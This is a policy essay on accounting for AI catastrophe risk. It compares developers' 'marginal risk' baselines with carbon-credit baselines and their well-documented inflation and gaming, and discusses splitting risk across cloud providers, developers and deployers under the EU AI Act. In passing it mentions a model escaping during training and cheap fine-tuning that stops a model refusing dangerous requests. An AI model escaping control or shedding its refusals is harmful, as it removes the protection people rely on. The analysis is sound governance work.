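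An outside body also has to decide which developers its baseline covers. InfoQ quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto adviser, as saying that a sample bill Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations. He puts the largest current models at about 10²⁷ and notes that the Californian and New York laws use 10²⁶. By his figures, the bill would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power of the largest, including those of start-ups that adapt an open model. Amodei says the rules he supports fall wholly or disproportionately on frontier companies. Lowering the cut-off brings in smaller developers whose models may be dangerous, but it also imposes fixed costs on companies that add little risk.

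Foreign developers are a harder problem. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is likely to be necessary. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland is right about the time required, a purely American baseline would bind American companies for a year at most before a foreign rival's conduct became an argument for loosening it.

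### A yardstick scaled to the frontier

An official baseline can also be circular. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes overseeing AI laboratories as bank regulators have overseen the financial system since 2008, by watching for risks that build up across the whole sector. The scheme covers systems that laboratories use internally, and riskier systems would need larger "buffers", such as more testing, tighter network isolation and more frequent audits.

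The size of the buffer depends largely on a score called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

score = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A is the system's autonomy as a fraction of that of the most autonomous system in the sector, and R is its reach as a fraction of that of the most widely deployed one. Mehta considers it an advantage that the reference points for A and R move with the sector.

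Suppose a system has 100 units of computing power, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, so its score is 40. Over the next year, every laboratory doubles the autonomy and reach of its systems. The system is now far more dangerous, but its score is still 40 because the system it is measured against has changed just as much. If its developer had changed nothing while the others doubled both, the score would have dropped to 10 and the developer would have needed a smaller buffer.

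A rise in computing power across all developers would show in the scores, because Mehta doesn't rescale C. But laboratories can connect a system to more tools and more of their internal networks without extra training. Mehta's Capability Surge Index might detect this. It tracks growth in the sector's combined scores, results on standard tests of autonomous work, and crossings of danger thresholds that the regulator declared in advance. If autonomy doubled in six months, test scores would probably rise and the buffers would tighten.

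However, the index measures how fast autonomy rises. Once the rise stopped, the index would fall back and the extra buffers would relax, even though every system would still be twice as autonomous as before. A slow rise might never look like a surge. Within the scheme, only the danger thresholds would show a rise whatever its speed, because they are fixed, and even they would not show further increases until a model reached the next one.

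A simple change would be to measure autonomy and reach against the leading systems of a fixed date and let the fractions exceed 1. The system in the example would then score 100 × 1.6 × 1, or 160, instead of 40. Mehta avoids permanent increases like this because, he argues, companies find it harder to plan around thresholds that move, and rules that relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive changes of government. He also concedes that his measures are estimates that still need trials. The political argument may well be right, but it is an argument for relaxing the buffers openly, whereas a score that stays at 40 while the danger grows relaxes them without the regulator knowing.

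## What carbon credits show about checking a counterfactual baseline

A developer that claims to add almost no risk is comparing the real world with one that nobody can observe. Carbon markets have paid people based on such comparisons for about twenty years, and researchers have now checked many of the claims.

A carbon credit certifies that a project has kept one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, out of the atmosphere. The project might be a wind farm, a protected forest or a chemical plant that burns its waste gas. A company or government buys the credit and counts it towards its own target, which lets it emit one more tonne. The two tonnes cancel out only if the project's tonne is real. Otherwise, total emissions rise by a tonne and the increase appears in nobody's accounts.

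The largest carbon credit scheme has been the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol. Projects in developing countries use it to sell credits to polluters in richer ones.

### How a project earns credits

A project's baseline is the emissions that would have occurred without it. The project earns credits for the gap between the baseline and its actual emissions, minus any emissions it shifts elsewhere. A credit is therefore a consequential figure, in the sense used in life-cycle assessment.

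The project must also be additional, meaning that the activity would not have happened without the money from selling credits (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*).

Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes a year and can install a boiler that cuts this to 90,000. The table gives four cases, in thousands of tonnes.

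| Case | Claimed baseline | Actual emissions | Credits | Cut caused by the credits | Credits for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate baseline | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Baseline includes an expansion that would never have happened | 120 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Same false baseline, no boiler | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Accurate baseline, but the factory would have bought the boiler anyway | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

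In the second case, power stations that buy the 30,000 credits can emit 30,000 tonnes more, while the factory has cut only 10,000. The scheme has raised emissions by 20,000 tonnes.

The CDM has relied mainly on three tests of additionality. In the investment test, the developer shows that the project would be unprofitable without credits, often by comparing its expected return with a benchmark. Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) point out in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* that the developer doesn't have to show that credits would make the project profitable. Credits raised the expected return on an average wind farm from about 7% to just under 10%. Uncertainty about costs and wind can easily be larger than that increase, so a slightly pessimistic forecast could make a farm the developer meant to build anyway look unprofitable. The test is more convincing for projects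 that capture methane from coal mines, where credits raised the average return from about 2% to about 30%.

In the barrier test, the developer points to an obstacle, such as a lack of trained staff, that would otherwise stop the project. Cames and colleagues would drop it as a separate test because these obstacles are subjective and auditors often can't verify them. The common-practice test checks whether similar projects are already widespread in the country. Cames and colleagues prefer this test because it uses information about the whole sector, not just the developer's own figures, but they think its thresholds should differ by technology.

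### What researchers found

Cames and colleagues assessed 12 project types that made up 85% of the credits the CDM could supply from 2013 to 2020. They studied the rules and economics of each type and checked how developers had applied each test in a random sample of 30 projects. They concluded that 85% of the projects, and 73% of the potential credits, were unlikely to represent emission cuts that were both additional and not overestimated. Only 2% of the projects and 7% of the potential credits were likely to do so.

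These figures reflect judgments about types of project, not a count of individual projects that failed. Wind and hydropower account for 4,372 of the 4,826 projects in the lowest category, so the headline result depends heavily on whether those two types were judged correctly.

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) tested the verdict on wind in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, using data on Indian wind farms. Their method identifies only the most obvious cases. If a developer built a farm without credits in a less windy place, further from a substation, a better-placed farm that received credits very likely didn't need them. They estimate that at least 52% of approved credits went to projects that developers would very likely have built anyway. In their working paper, which covered 1,350 farms, they noted that people had expected the CDM to make a significant difference in India.

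Forest projects have a different weakness, because their developers forecast how much forest would disappear without protection. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) checked these forecasts at 26 sites in six countries by comparing each site with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of similar areas outside the project. It found that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed.

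Probst and colleagues calculate that the forest projects studied by West's group, in this paper and an earlier one, achieved 8.2% of the reductions for which they received credits. Another group, using different controls on a partly overlapping set of projects, arrived at 42%. For the 26 projects that both groups studied, the figures were 10.5% and 18.5%. Both groups agree that the credits were heavily inflated, but the estimates depend greatly on the choice of control areas.

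Probst and colleagues' own review combines 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which cover about a fifth of all credits issued. It estimates that less than 16% of the credits represent real reductions, although its totals, 812 million doubtful credits out of 972 million, give slightly more than 16%. The share varies widely by type:

| Project type | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas | 68% |
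| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another waste gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% |

The two zeros mean that studies found no statistically significant effect, so the review may have missed small real reductions. The review also leaves out the risk that a protected forest later burns down, which would lower the true shares.

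The American forests show that a baseline can be inflated without anyone lying. The rules often set the baseline at the average carbon stored in forests of the same type in the region. Suppose that average is 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. An owner who has always logged lightly, and whose forest holds 130 tonnes, can collect 30 credits per hectare without changing anything. One study of 90 projects found that enrolled land had been logged less heavily for decades. Economists call this adverse selection, because the scheme attracts the people who gain most from its errors.

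### Plants that raised their own baselines

HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, warms the planet so strongly that the CDM gave 11,700 credits for each tonne destroyed. The equipment to burn it cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*).

Suppose a plant makes 20,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and can keep its waste rate at 2%, which gives 400 tonnes of HFC-23. If it lets the rate rise to 3%, it has 600 tonnes to burn and earns 2.34 million more credits. At €10 a credit, that is over €23 million a year for destroying gas it could have avoided making.

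The CDM tried to prevent plants from inflating their baselines. For most plants, it calculated the baseline by multiplying their highest annual output of HCFC-22 between 2001 and 2004 by their lowest waste rate in those years or 3%, whichever was lower. But the scheme had become public in 2003, so managers still had time to raise output to earn more credits. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence that plants did so.

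Plants also responded to the rules once crediting began. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that the yearly output of several plants matched the amount eligible for credits. The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, defended the method. But a UN panel confirmed major loopholes, and the CDM's board suspended the method in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011).

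Russian plants went further under Joint Implementation, a sister scheme. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised their waste gas production to unprecedented levels. Probst and colleagues report that SF6 waste reached up to 85 times the standard international estimate.

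Munnings and colleagues dispute that the Chinese and Mexican plants did much net harm. The CDM kept each baseline fixed while demand for HCFC-22 grew, so plants also destroyed gas for which they received no credits. In the middle scenario, 12 plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted without the scheme, and destroyed 5,941 tonnes without credit. If emissions would have grown more slowly without the scheme, the same plants caused a net increase of 7,977 tonnes, and if they would have grown faster, a net cut of 34,000 tonnes. Even with good records of what each plant did, the researchers could not determine whether the scheme had raised or lowered emissions.

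Better information might not have solved the problem. In a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) describes a game in which the regulator knows the true baseline and still issues false credits. Suppose an investor can build a plant that emits 100 tonnes, or put the money into something else that emits 10. The plant is worth building only if the investor can sell credits for a filter that cuts its emissions to 20. The regulator would like to refuse the credits, but once the plant exists, refusing would leave emissions at 100 and approving them would cut emissions to 20, so it approves them. The investor expects this and builds the plant, so emissions are 20 tonnes instead of 10.

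Calel concludes that a regulator must be able to commit to refusing. The CDM made such a commitment when it barred new plants from HFC-23 credits, but this didn't stop existing plants from changing their output.

### Replies and reforms

IETA (2017), the emissions-trading industry's association, replied to Cames and colleagues that the CDM's benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings and that it had steadily improved. Cames and colleagues accept that the CDM brought technology and money to developing countries, but not that its credits improved. In 2007, about two-thirds of its project portfolio came from projects with no income except credits, whose claim to need the credits is the easiest to believe. For 2013 to 2020, the share was under a quarter.

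Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits, disputed the press's description of many forest credits as "worthless" and questioned the method of the study by West and colleagues, though it agreed there was room for improvement. Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that in November 2023 Verra published a new forest method under which it manages the setting of baselines itself. Under this method, the party that profits most from the forecast no longer makes it, although a certifier also has an interest in a busy market.

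Other reforms have narrowed what can earn credits. Verra and the Gold Standard, another certifier, now exclude wind power in most countries, but the newer Global Carbon Council still accepts it. The CDM cut the maximum waste rate for HFC-23 plants to 1%, but most plants never used the new method because demand for their credits had collapsed. The European Union had banned these credits from its carbon market starting in 2013. For cookstoves, Probst and colleagues found the lowest risk of inflated credits in a method that meters fuel or stove use instead of relying on surveys.

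The Paris Agreement replaces the Clean Development Mechanism and adds a useful safeguard. A country that sells an emissions reduction abroad must add the same amount to its own reported emissions. A country with a demanding climate target loses by selling false credits, because it has to make up the difference at home, but a country with a weak target has no such reason to be careful.

The underlying tests seem to have changed less. The Paris Agreement's trading rules, China's new credit programme and India's new carbon market all allow offsets under rules similar to those of the Clean Development Mechanism, according to an article on the development economics website VoxDev that cites 2025 research.

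### Companies that write their own baselines

An AI company that argues from marginal risk sets its own baseline, much as a carbon project developer does. It chooses which rival models to count and judges what would happen without its own model. Carbon developers set their baselines under published methods, with outside auditors, and about five-sixths of the credits in Probst and colleagues' review were still doubtful. AI companies have no agreed method, and outsiders rarely check their comparisons.

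Nobody observes the world without the company's model, so a mistaken estimate can go uncorrected indefinitely. The mistakes are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose dropping a safeguard would add 0.3 percentage points of risk at each of ten companies, and their estimates are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. If their policies allow the change whenever the estimate is 0.2 or less, only companies that have underestimated the risk will drop the safeguard, even though the average estimate is correct. The American scheme similarly drew in owners whose forests were already above average.

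### Where the comparison breaks down

Part of a rival baseline can be checked because it consists of models that already exist. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test what it does, as the UK's AI Security Institute has done for hacking, whereas nobody could inspect the factory expansion that never happened. A regulator could have the same independent body test the company's model and its rivals' models, which would remove much of the company's freedom to choose favourable figures. But tests of ability can't show how many wrongdoers would switch to a rival's model, so that part of the baseline is as hypothetical as a deforestation forecast.

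AI companies would also inflate the baseline differently from HFC-23 plants, which gained by raising their own emissions while the regulator was measuring them. Under a rival baseline, a company's own past doesn't matter, and it gains by overstating the danger of other companies' models. One sign of this would be a company testing its rivals' models harder than its own. OpenAI did the opposite with gpt-oss, when it trained its own model for malicious use and compared it mostly with rival models that had not been trained that way.

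A rival accused of weak safeguards can also object, since the accusation may lose it customers and it has the evidence to answer. In a carbon sale, buyer and seller both benefit from a generous baseline, and no one represents the forest. The check would be weaker where baselines are circular, because a rival that wants to loosen its own safeguards may not mind if people believe the industry is careless.

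The HFC-23 case applies more directly when a company measures a new model against its own previous one. The company could release a riskier model than it otherwise would so that the next one appears to add little risk. Companies could game a fixed baseline in the same way if the regulator announced the date in advance, as the CDM in effect did, and based each company's baseline on its own models at that date.

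## Counting risk that passes through developers, compute providers and deployers

The companies that share a risk in the earlier examples are mostly rivals, but a risk can also pass through companies that do different jobs. A cloud company rents out the chips, a developer trains the model that runs on them, and a deployer builds the model into a product.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a wrongdoer uses such a product for a catastrophic cyberattack, and that the chance would be zero if any one of the three companies had stayed out of the business. Each company's marginal risk is then 1%, so the three charges sum to 3%, three times the total risk.

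The companies in a chain are complements, like the two AI models that were dangerous only together. A wrongdoer needs all of them, so removing any one ends the danger, and marginal charges are therefore too high. Marginal charges on rivals are too low because the wrongdoer needs only one of them, so removing one changes nothing.

Real chains have rivals at each link, which can reverse the error and make the charges undercount the risk. Suppose two cloud companies, two developers and two deployers each offer the same service, and the wrongdoer needs one company of each kind. Removing any one of the six leaves the risk unchanged, so every marginal charge is zero, although the total risk is still 1%. The standalone charges are also zero because no company is dangerous alone. If the cloud companies merged, the merged company's marginal charge would be the full 1%, and the other four companies'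 charges would still be zero.

### The same tonne in several accounts

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions routinely count them along supply chains. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own boilers, vehicles and plants, Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers all other emissions among its suppliers and customers.

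Suppose a power station burns gas to run a bakery's ovens and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide. The tonne is Scope 1 for the power station and Scope 2 for the bakery. It is also Scope 3 for the gas supplier, the mill that sold the flour and the supermarket that sells the bread. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting* points out that only one company reports a given tonne as Scope 1 and only one as Scope 2, but many may report it as Scope 3. Adding up companies' Scope 3 emissions therefore gives a larger total than counting each tonne once.

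The Protocol accepts this double counting because each company learns about emissions it might influence. The supermarket, for example, could choose a bakery with electric ovens and a cleaner supplier. But adding up the companies' Scope 3 figures would count the same emissions more than once, so the sum can't be compared with a carbon budget.

The institute also notes that a carmaker reports all the fuel this year's cars will burn over their lifetimes as if they burned it in one year. The same mistake could occur in a risk budget, because it covers a stated period. If a developer counted all future misuse of a downloadable model in the year of release, while a cloud company counted its risk year by year, their figures would not be comparable.

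### Dividing a footprint by value added

In *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007) look for a way to give every company in a supply chain a figure without double counting. They want an account that covers both producers and consumers, adds up to the national total and includes each product's full life cycle. They argue that an account can strictly meet only two of these three requirements at once.

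Their example is the land, in hectares, needed to produce a jar of food. A sand mine supplies a glass maker, which supplies a container maker, which supplies a food manufacturer. The table shows the land each business uses directly, then four ways of reporting it.

| | Own land | Own land and all suppliers' | 50–50 split | 50–50 split with a reseller | Split by value added, with a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
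| Sand mine | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Glass maker | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Container maker | 0.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Food manufacturer | 0.2 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Reseller | – | – | – | 0.35 | 0 |
| Consumer | 0 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 8.8 | 42.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

If everyone reports their suppliers' land as well as their own, the sum is nearly five times the land in use. Under the 50–50 split, each company keeps half of what reaches it and passes the other half on. The shares then sum to the correct total, but a company that only resells the jar halves the consumer's figure. Companies could therefore shrink their figures by adding middlemen to the chain.

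In Lenzen and colleagues' solution, each company keeps a fraction of the footprint equal to its value added divided by its sales. The container maker adds $4.8 million of value and sells $8 million of containers, so it keeps 60% of the footprint. A reseller that adds no value keeps nothing, and the consumer's figure stays at 0.42 however many resellers there are. Splitting a manufacturer into two firms doesn't change the share passed on either. The food manufacturer buys $8 million of containers and adds $14 million of value, so it passes on 8/22 of the footprint it receives. If two firms added $4 million and then $10 million instead, the first would pass on 8/12 and the second 12/22 of that, which is also 8/22.

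They use value added because a company that adds a lot of value usually has a lot of control over the product. In AI, a company can have that control with no value added. A developer that gives away a model's weights earns nothing from them, so this rule would charge it nothing, even though it alone decided whether anyone could download the model. The method also starts from a known figure for each company's own land, but the 1% risk of a cyberattack that needed all three companies has no such starting point, because it did not arise at any one of them.

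### Shapley shares along a chain

*Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* proposes using Shapley values to divide a supply chain's emissions among companies that pay a carbon tax or an internal carbon price. The shares add up to the chain's total emissions. Of all rules with this property, the Shapley rule has the smallest worst-case departure from the socially best level of pollution when companies keep their costs of cutting pollution secret.

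Ciardiello, Genovese and Simpson (2018), in *A unified cooperative model for environmental costs in supply chains*, show how the calculation works when each company supplies only the next one. The accountant lists the companies responsible for each stage of production and divides that stage's emissions equally among them. The AI chain works the same way, so the cloud company, the developer and the deployer would each be charged 0.33%.

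Someone must first decide who is responsible for each stage. Ciardiello and colleagues compare three principles for dividing the emissions from a litre of milk. If each company is responsible only for its own stage, the animal feed producer's share is 21%. If suppliers are also responsible for what happens after them, its share is 55%. If customers are responsible for what happened before them, its share is 3.5%, and the retailer and the consumer have about 23% each. Under each principle, the shares are Shapley shares and add up to the total emissions.

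The regulator must still decide which companies to list when it calculates each share from R(S), the risk with only the companies in S. Each added company that the wrongdoer needs lowers the developer's share. If the regulator also listed the chip maker, the developer's charge would fall from 0.33% to 0.25%, although the developer had done nothing differently.

Requiring shares to add up to the total also weakens incentives. *Double counting in supply chain carbon footprinting* (Caro, Corbett and colleagues, 2013) models emissions that several companies can jointly reduce. It finds that a regulator has to allocate more than the total emissions to get the best effort from every company, even when the carbon tax equals the true social cost of carbon. This agrees with Holmström's result about teams and with the example of the two complementary models, whose Shapley shares were too small to make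 either developer buy a worthwhile safeguard.

The two papers are compatible, since one finds the best rule among those whose charges add up to the total, and the other estimates what is lost by requiring this.

### Three kinds of AI chain

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller dataset. Suppose a base model carries a 0.2% risk, and a second company's fine-tuning raises this to 1%. The second company has nothing to fine-tune without the base model, so the developer's marginal risk is the whole 1%. The fine-tuner's marginal risk is 0.8%. If each company is charged its marginal risk, the charges sum to 1.8%. The Shapley shares are 0.6% for the developer and 0.4% for the fine-tuner.

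A regulator could also charge each company for the risk it added when it acted, which is 0.2% for the developer and 0.8% for the fine-tuner. Among rivals, this method rewards waiting, because they can partly choose the order of release. Here the order is fixed, because the base model has to come first. The method's weakness is that a developer that publishes its weights can foresee dangerous fine-tuning but would be charged nothing for it. If the fine-tuner is the wrongdoer, working at home on downloaded weights, the regulator would be charging the 0.8% to someone who will ignore the charge.

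Suppose the five developers with independent 2% accident risks all rent chips from one cloud company, and no other company could host them. The cloud company's marginal risk is the full combined risk of 9.61%. The developers' marginal charges sum to 9.22%, so all six charges sum to 18.83%, nearly twice the combined risk. Shapley shares would be 4.87% for the cloud company and 0.95% for each developer. But if a second cloud company could take on all five developers, the first one's marginal charge would fall to zero, even though the same customers would still be running the same systems on its chips.

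Deployers often add risk by connecting a model to tools. Suppose a model carries a 0.1% risk as a chatbot, and two deployers each add 0.3%, one by letting it operate a power company's equipment and the other by letting it move money between banks. The total is 0.7%. Each deployer's marginal risk is 0.3% and the developer's is 0.7%, because none of the risk would exist without its model, so the charges sum to 1.3%. Charging each deployer for the tools it added and the developer only for the chatbot would bring the sum down to 0.7%. This division seems sensible if the developer can't see what deployers connect to its model, but less so if it sells the model as an agent that can operate equipment.

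### One charge, a split or separate accounts

A regulator has several options for the original chain, which carries a 1% risk. The value-added row assumes that, of every $10 a customer pays, the cloud company adds $6, the developer $3 and the deployer $1.

| Rule | Cloud company | Developer | Deployer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal charges, added together | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Charge the developer only | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
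| Equal (Shapley) split | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 1% |
| Split by value added | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Separate accounts | 1% | 1% | 1% | never added |

Charging at one point in the chain is the simplest rule to run, especially where there are a dozen developers and thousands of deployers. It gives the uncharged companies no direct reason to take care, though a charged developer could pay them to or refuse to work with careless ones. Caro and colleagues consider a version in which one leading company offsets the whole chain's emissions and recovers part of the cost from the others by contract. They find that even then, inducing the best effort requires allocating more than the chain's total emissions.

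Splitting the charge keeps the total correct and gives every company some reason to be careful, but not enough. The regulator also has to defend the proportions, which range from 0.1% to 0.33% for the same deployer.

With separate accounts, the regulator keeps one for each kind of company and never adds them together, much as nobody should add one company's Scope 3 emissions to another's. Each account then records the same 1% risk for a different kind of company. The regulator compares only one account with the budget and uses the others to find out who could remove the danger most cheaply.

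The developers' account is the best one to compare with the budget, because every AI catastrophe involves some developer's system. A catastrophe can happen without a deployer, if a model escapes during training, or without a cloud company, if a wrongdoer runs downloaded weights on his own machines. The regulator still needs a rule for dividing risk among rival developers, such as the Shapley share, or the account will understate the risk from substitute systems.

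### Adding dataset, hardware and model risk

Parts of a single AI system also form a kind of chain. Banerjee and Raju, whose risk budget covers one system, write its risk as a sum:

R ≈ dataset risk + hardware risk + model risk

The total budget is the sum of three smaller budgets, one for each component, and each component must stay within its own. This is stricter than a limit on the total. If each budget is 3 units, a system fails if its model carries 5 units and its other two components carry 1 each, although its total of 7 is under 9.

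Here R is expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Unlike probabilities, expected harms can be added even when the events are correlated. If five developers each have a 2% chance of an accident, and every accident does $1 trillion of damage regardless of the others, the total expected harm is $100 billion, but the chance of at least one accident depends on how the accidents are related.

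The sum is valid only if it counts each harm once. Suppose a system can help with a biological weapon only because it learned from dangerous laboratory data, has enough computing power and runs a model that doesn't refuse. Each component is then necessary for the whole harm, so each has a counterfactual figure of R, and the three sum to 3R. Banerjee and Raju avoid this by calling their split "operational". Their rating procedure includes any interaction between the components in the three shares, and they don't claim that the components are causally independent.

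That makes the equation true by construction, but the shares then don't measure how much harm a fix would prevent. Suppose the expected harm is 10 units, the shares are equal, and each component has a budget of 3. All three are slightly over budget at 3.33. Removing the dangerous data would prevent all 10 units, so restricting the hardware and the model as well would waste effort. This matters because CENTRY's main purpose is to use its component ratings to choose what to restrict. Banerjee and Raju allow for extra interaction terms, which would help, but the budget would then have to cover the interactions too.

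Component budgets are harder to add up across several companies. If one company supplies the data, another rents out the hardware and a third trains the model, each component budget becomes a different company's allowance, and no single operator controls them all. A regulator that added the budgets of five rival systems would also count one terrorist's attack five times if each system's figure included it.

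### What European rules assign to each company

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the model's provider, usually the company that developed it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for the rest. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

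When a company only builds a system on another developer's model, Europe mostly charges at one point. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that such a company has no model duties beyond those the original developer already bears. It may still have duties for the system itself. The code of practice, which providers can sign to show that they meet their model duties, follows the same division because it addresses providers.

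Above the threshold, the rule resembles charging each company for what it added. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a modifier's duties extend only to its modification. But the original developer's later fine-tuning always counts as part of the same model, so the developer could still be charged for risk it adds after release.

The Commission's draft guidelines treated the most capable models more strictly. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a modifier that became the provider of a model with systemic risk would need a new assessment of that risk, not one limited to its own change. The fine-tuner in the example would have to assess the full 1%, not just the 0.8% it added. Two companies can assess the same risk without harm, but a regulator that charged both against a budget would count the base model's 0.2% twice.

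The duty can also move along the chain by contract. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that if a developer explicitly excludes use in the EU, a company that brings the model to the EU market in its own system becomes the provider. A shared budget that copied this rule would let a developer avoid its entire charge by adding an exclusion to its licence, even if its model were just as dangerous.

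The one-third threshold measures how much compute a modifier uses, which is a poor guide to how much risk the modification adds. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a modifier would need more than 10²⁵ to become a provider, but someone could train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of that. A budget that used the same threshold would charge the added risk to the original developer. This is probably right for a model with downloadable weights, since the developer was the only company in the chain that could have withheld them.
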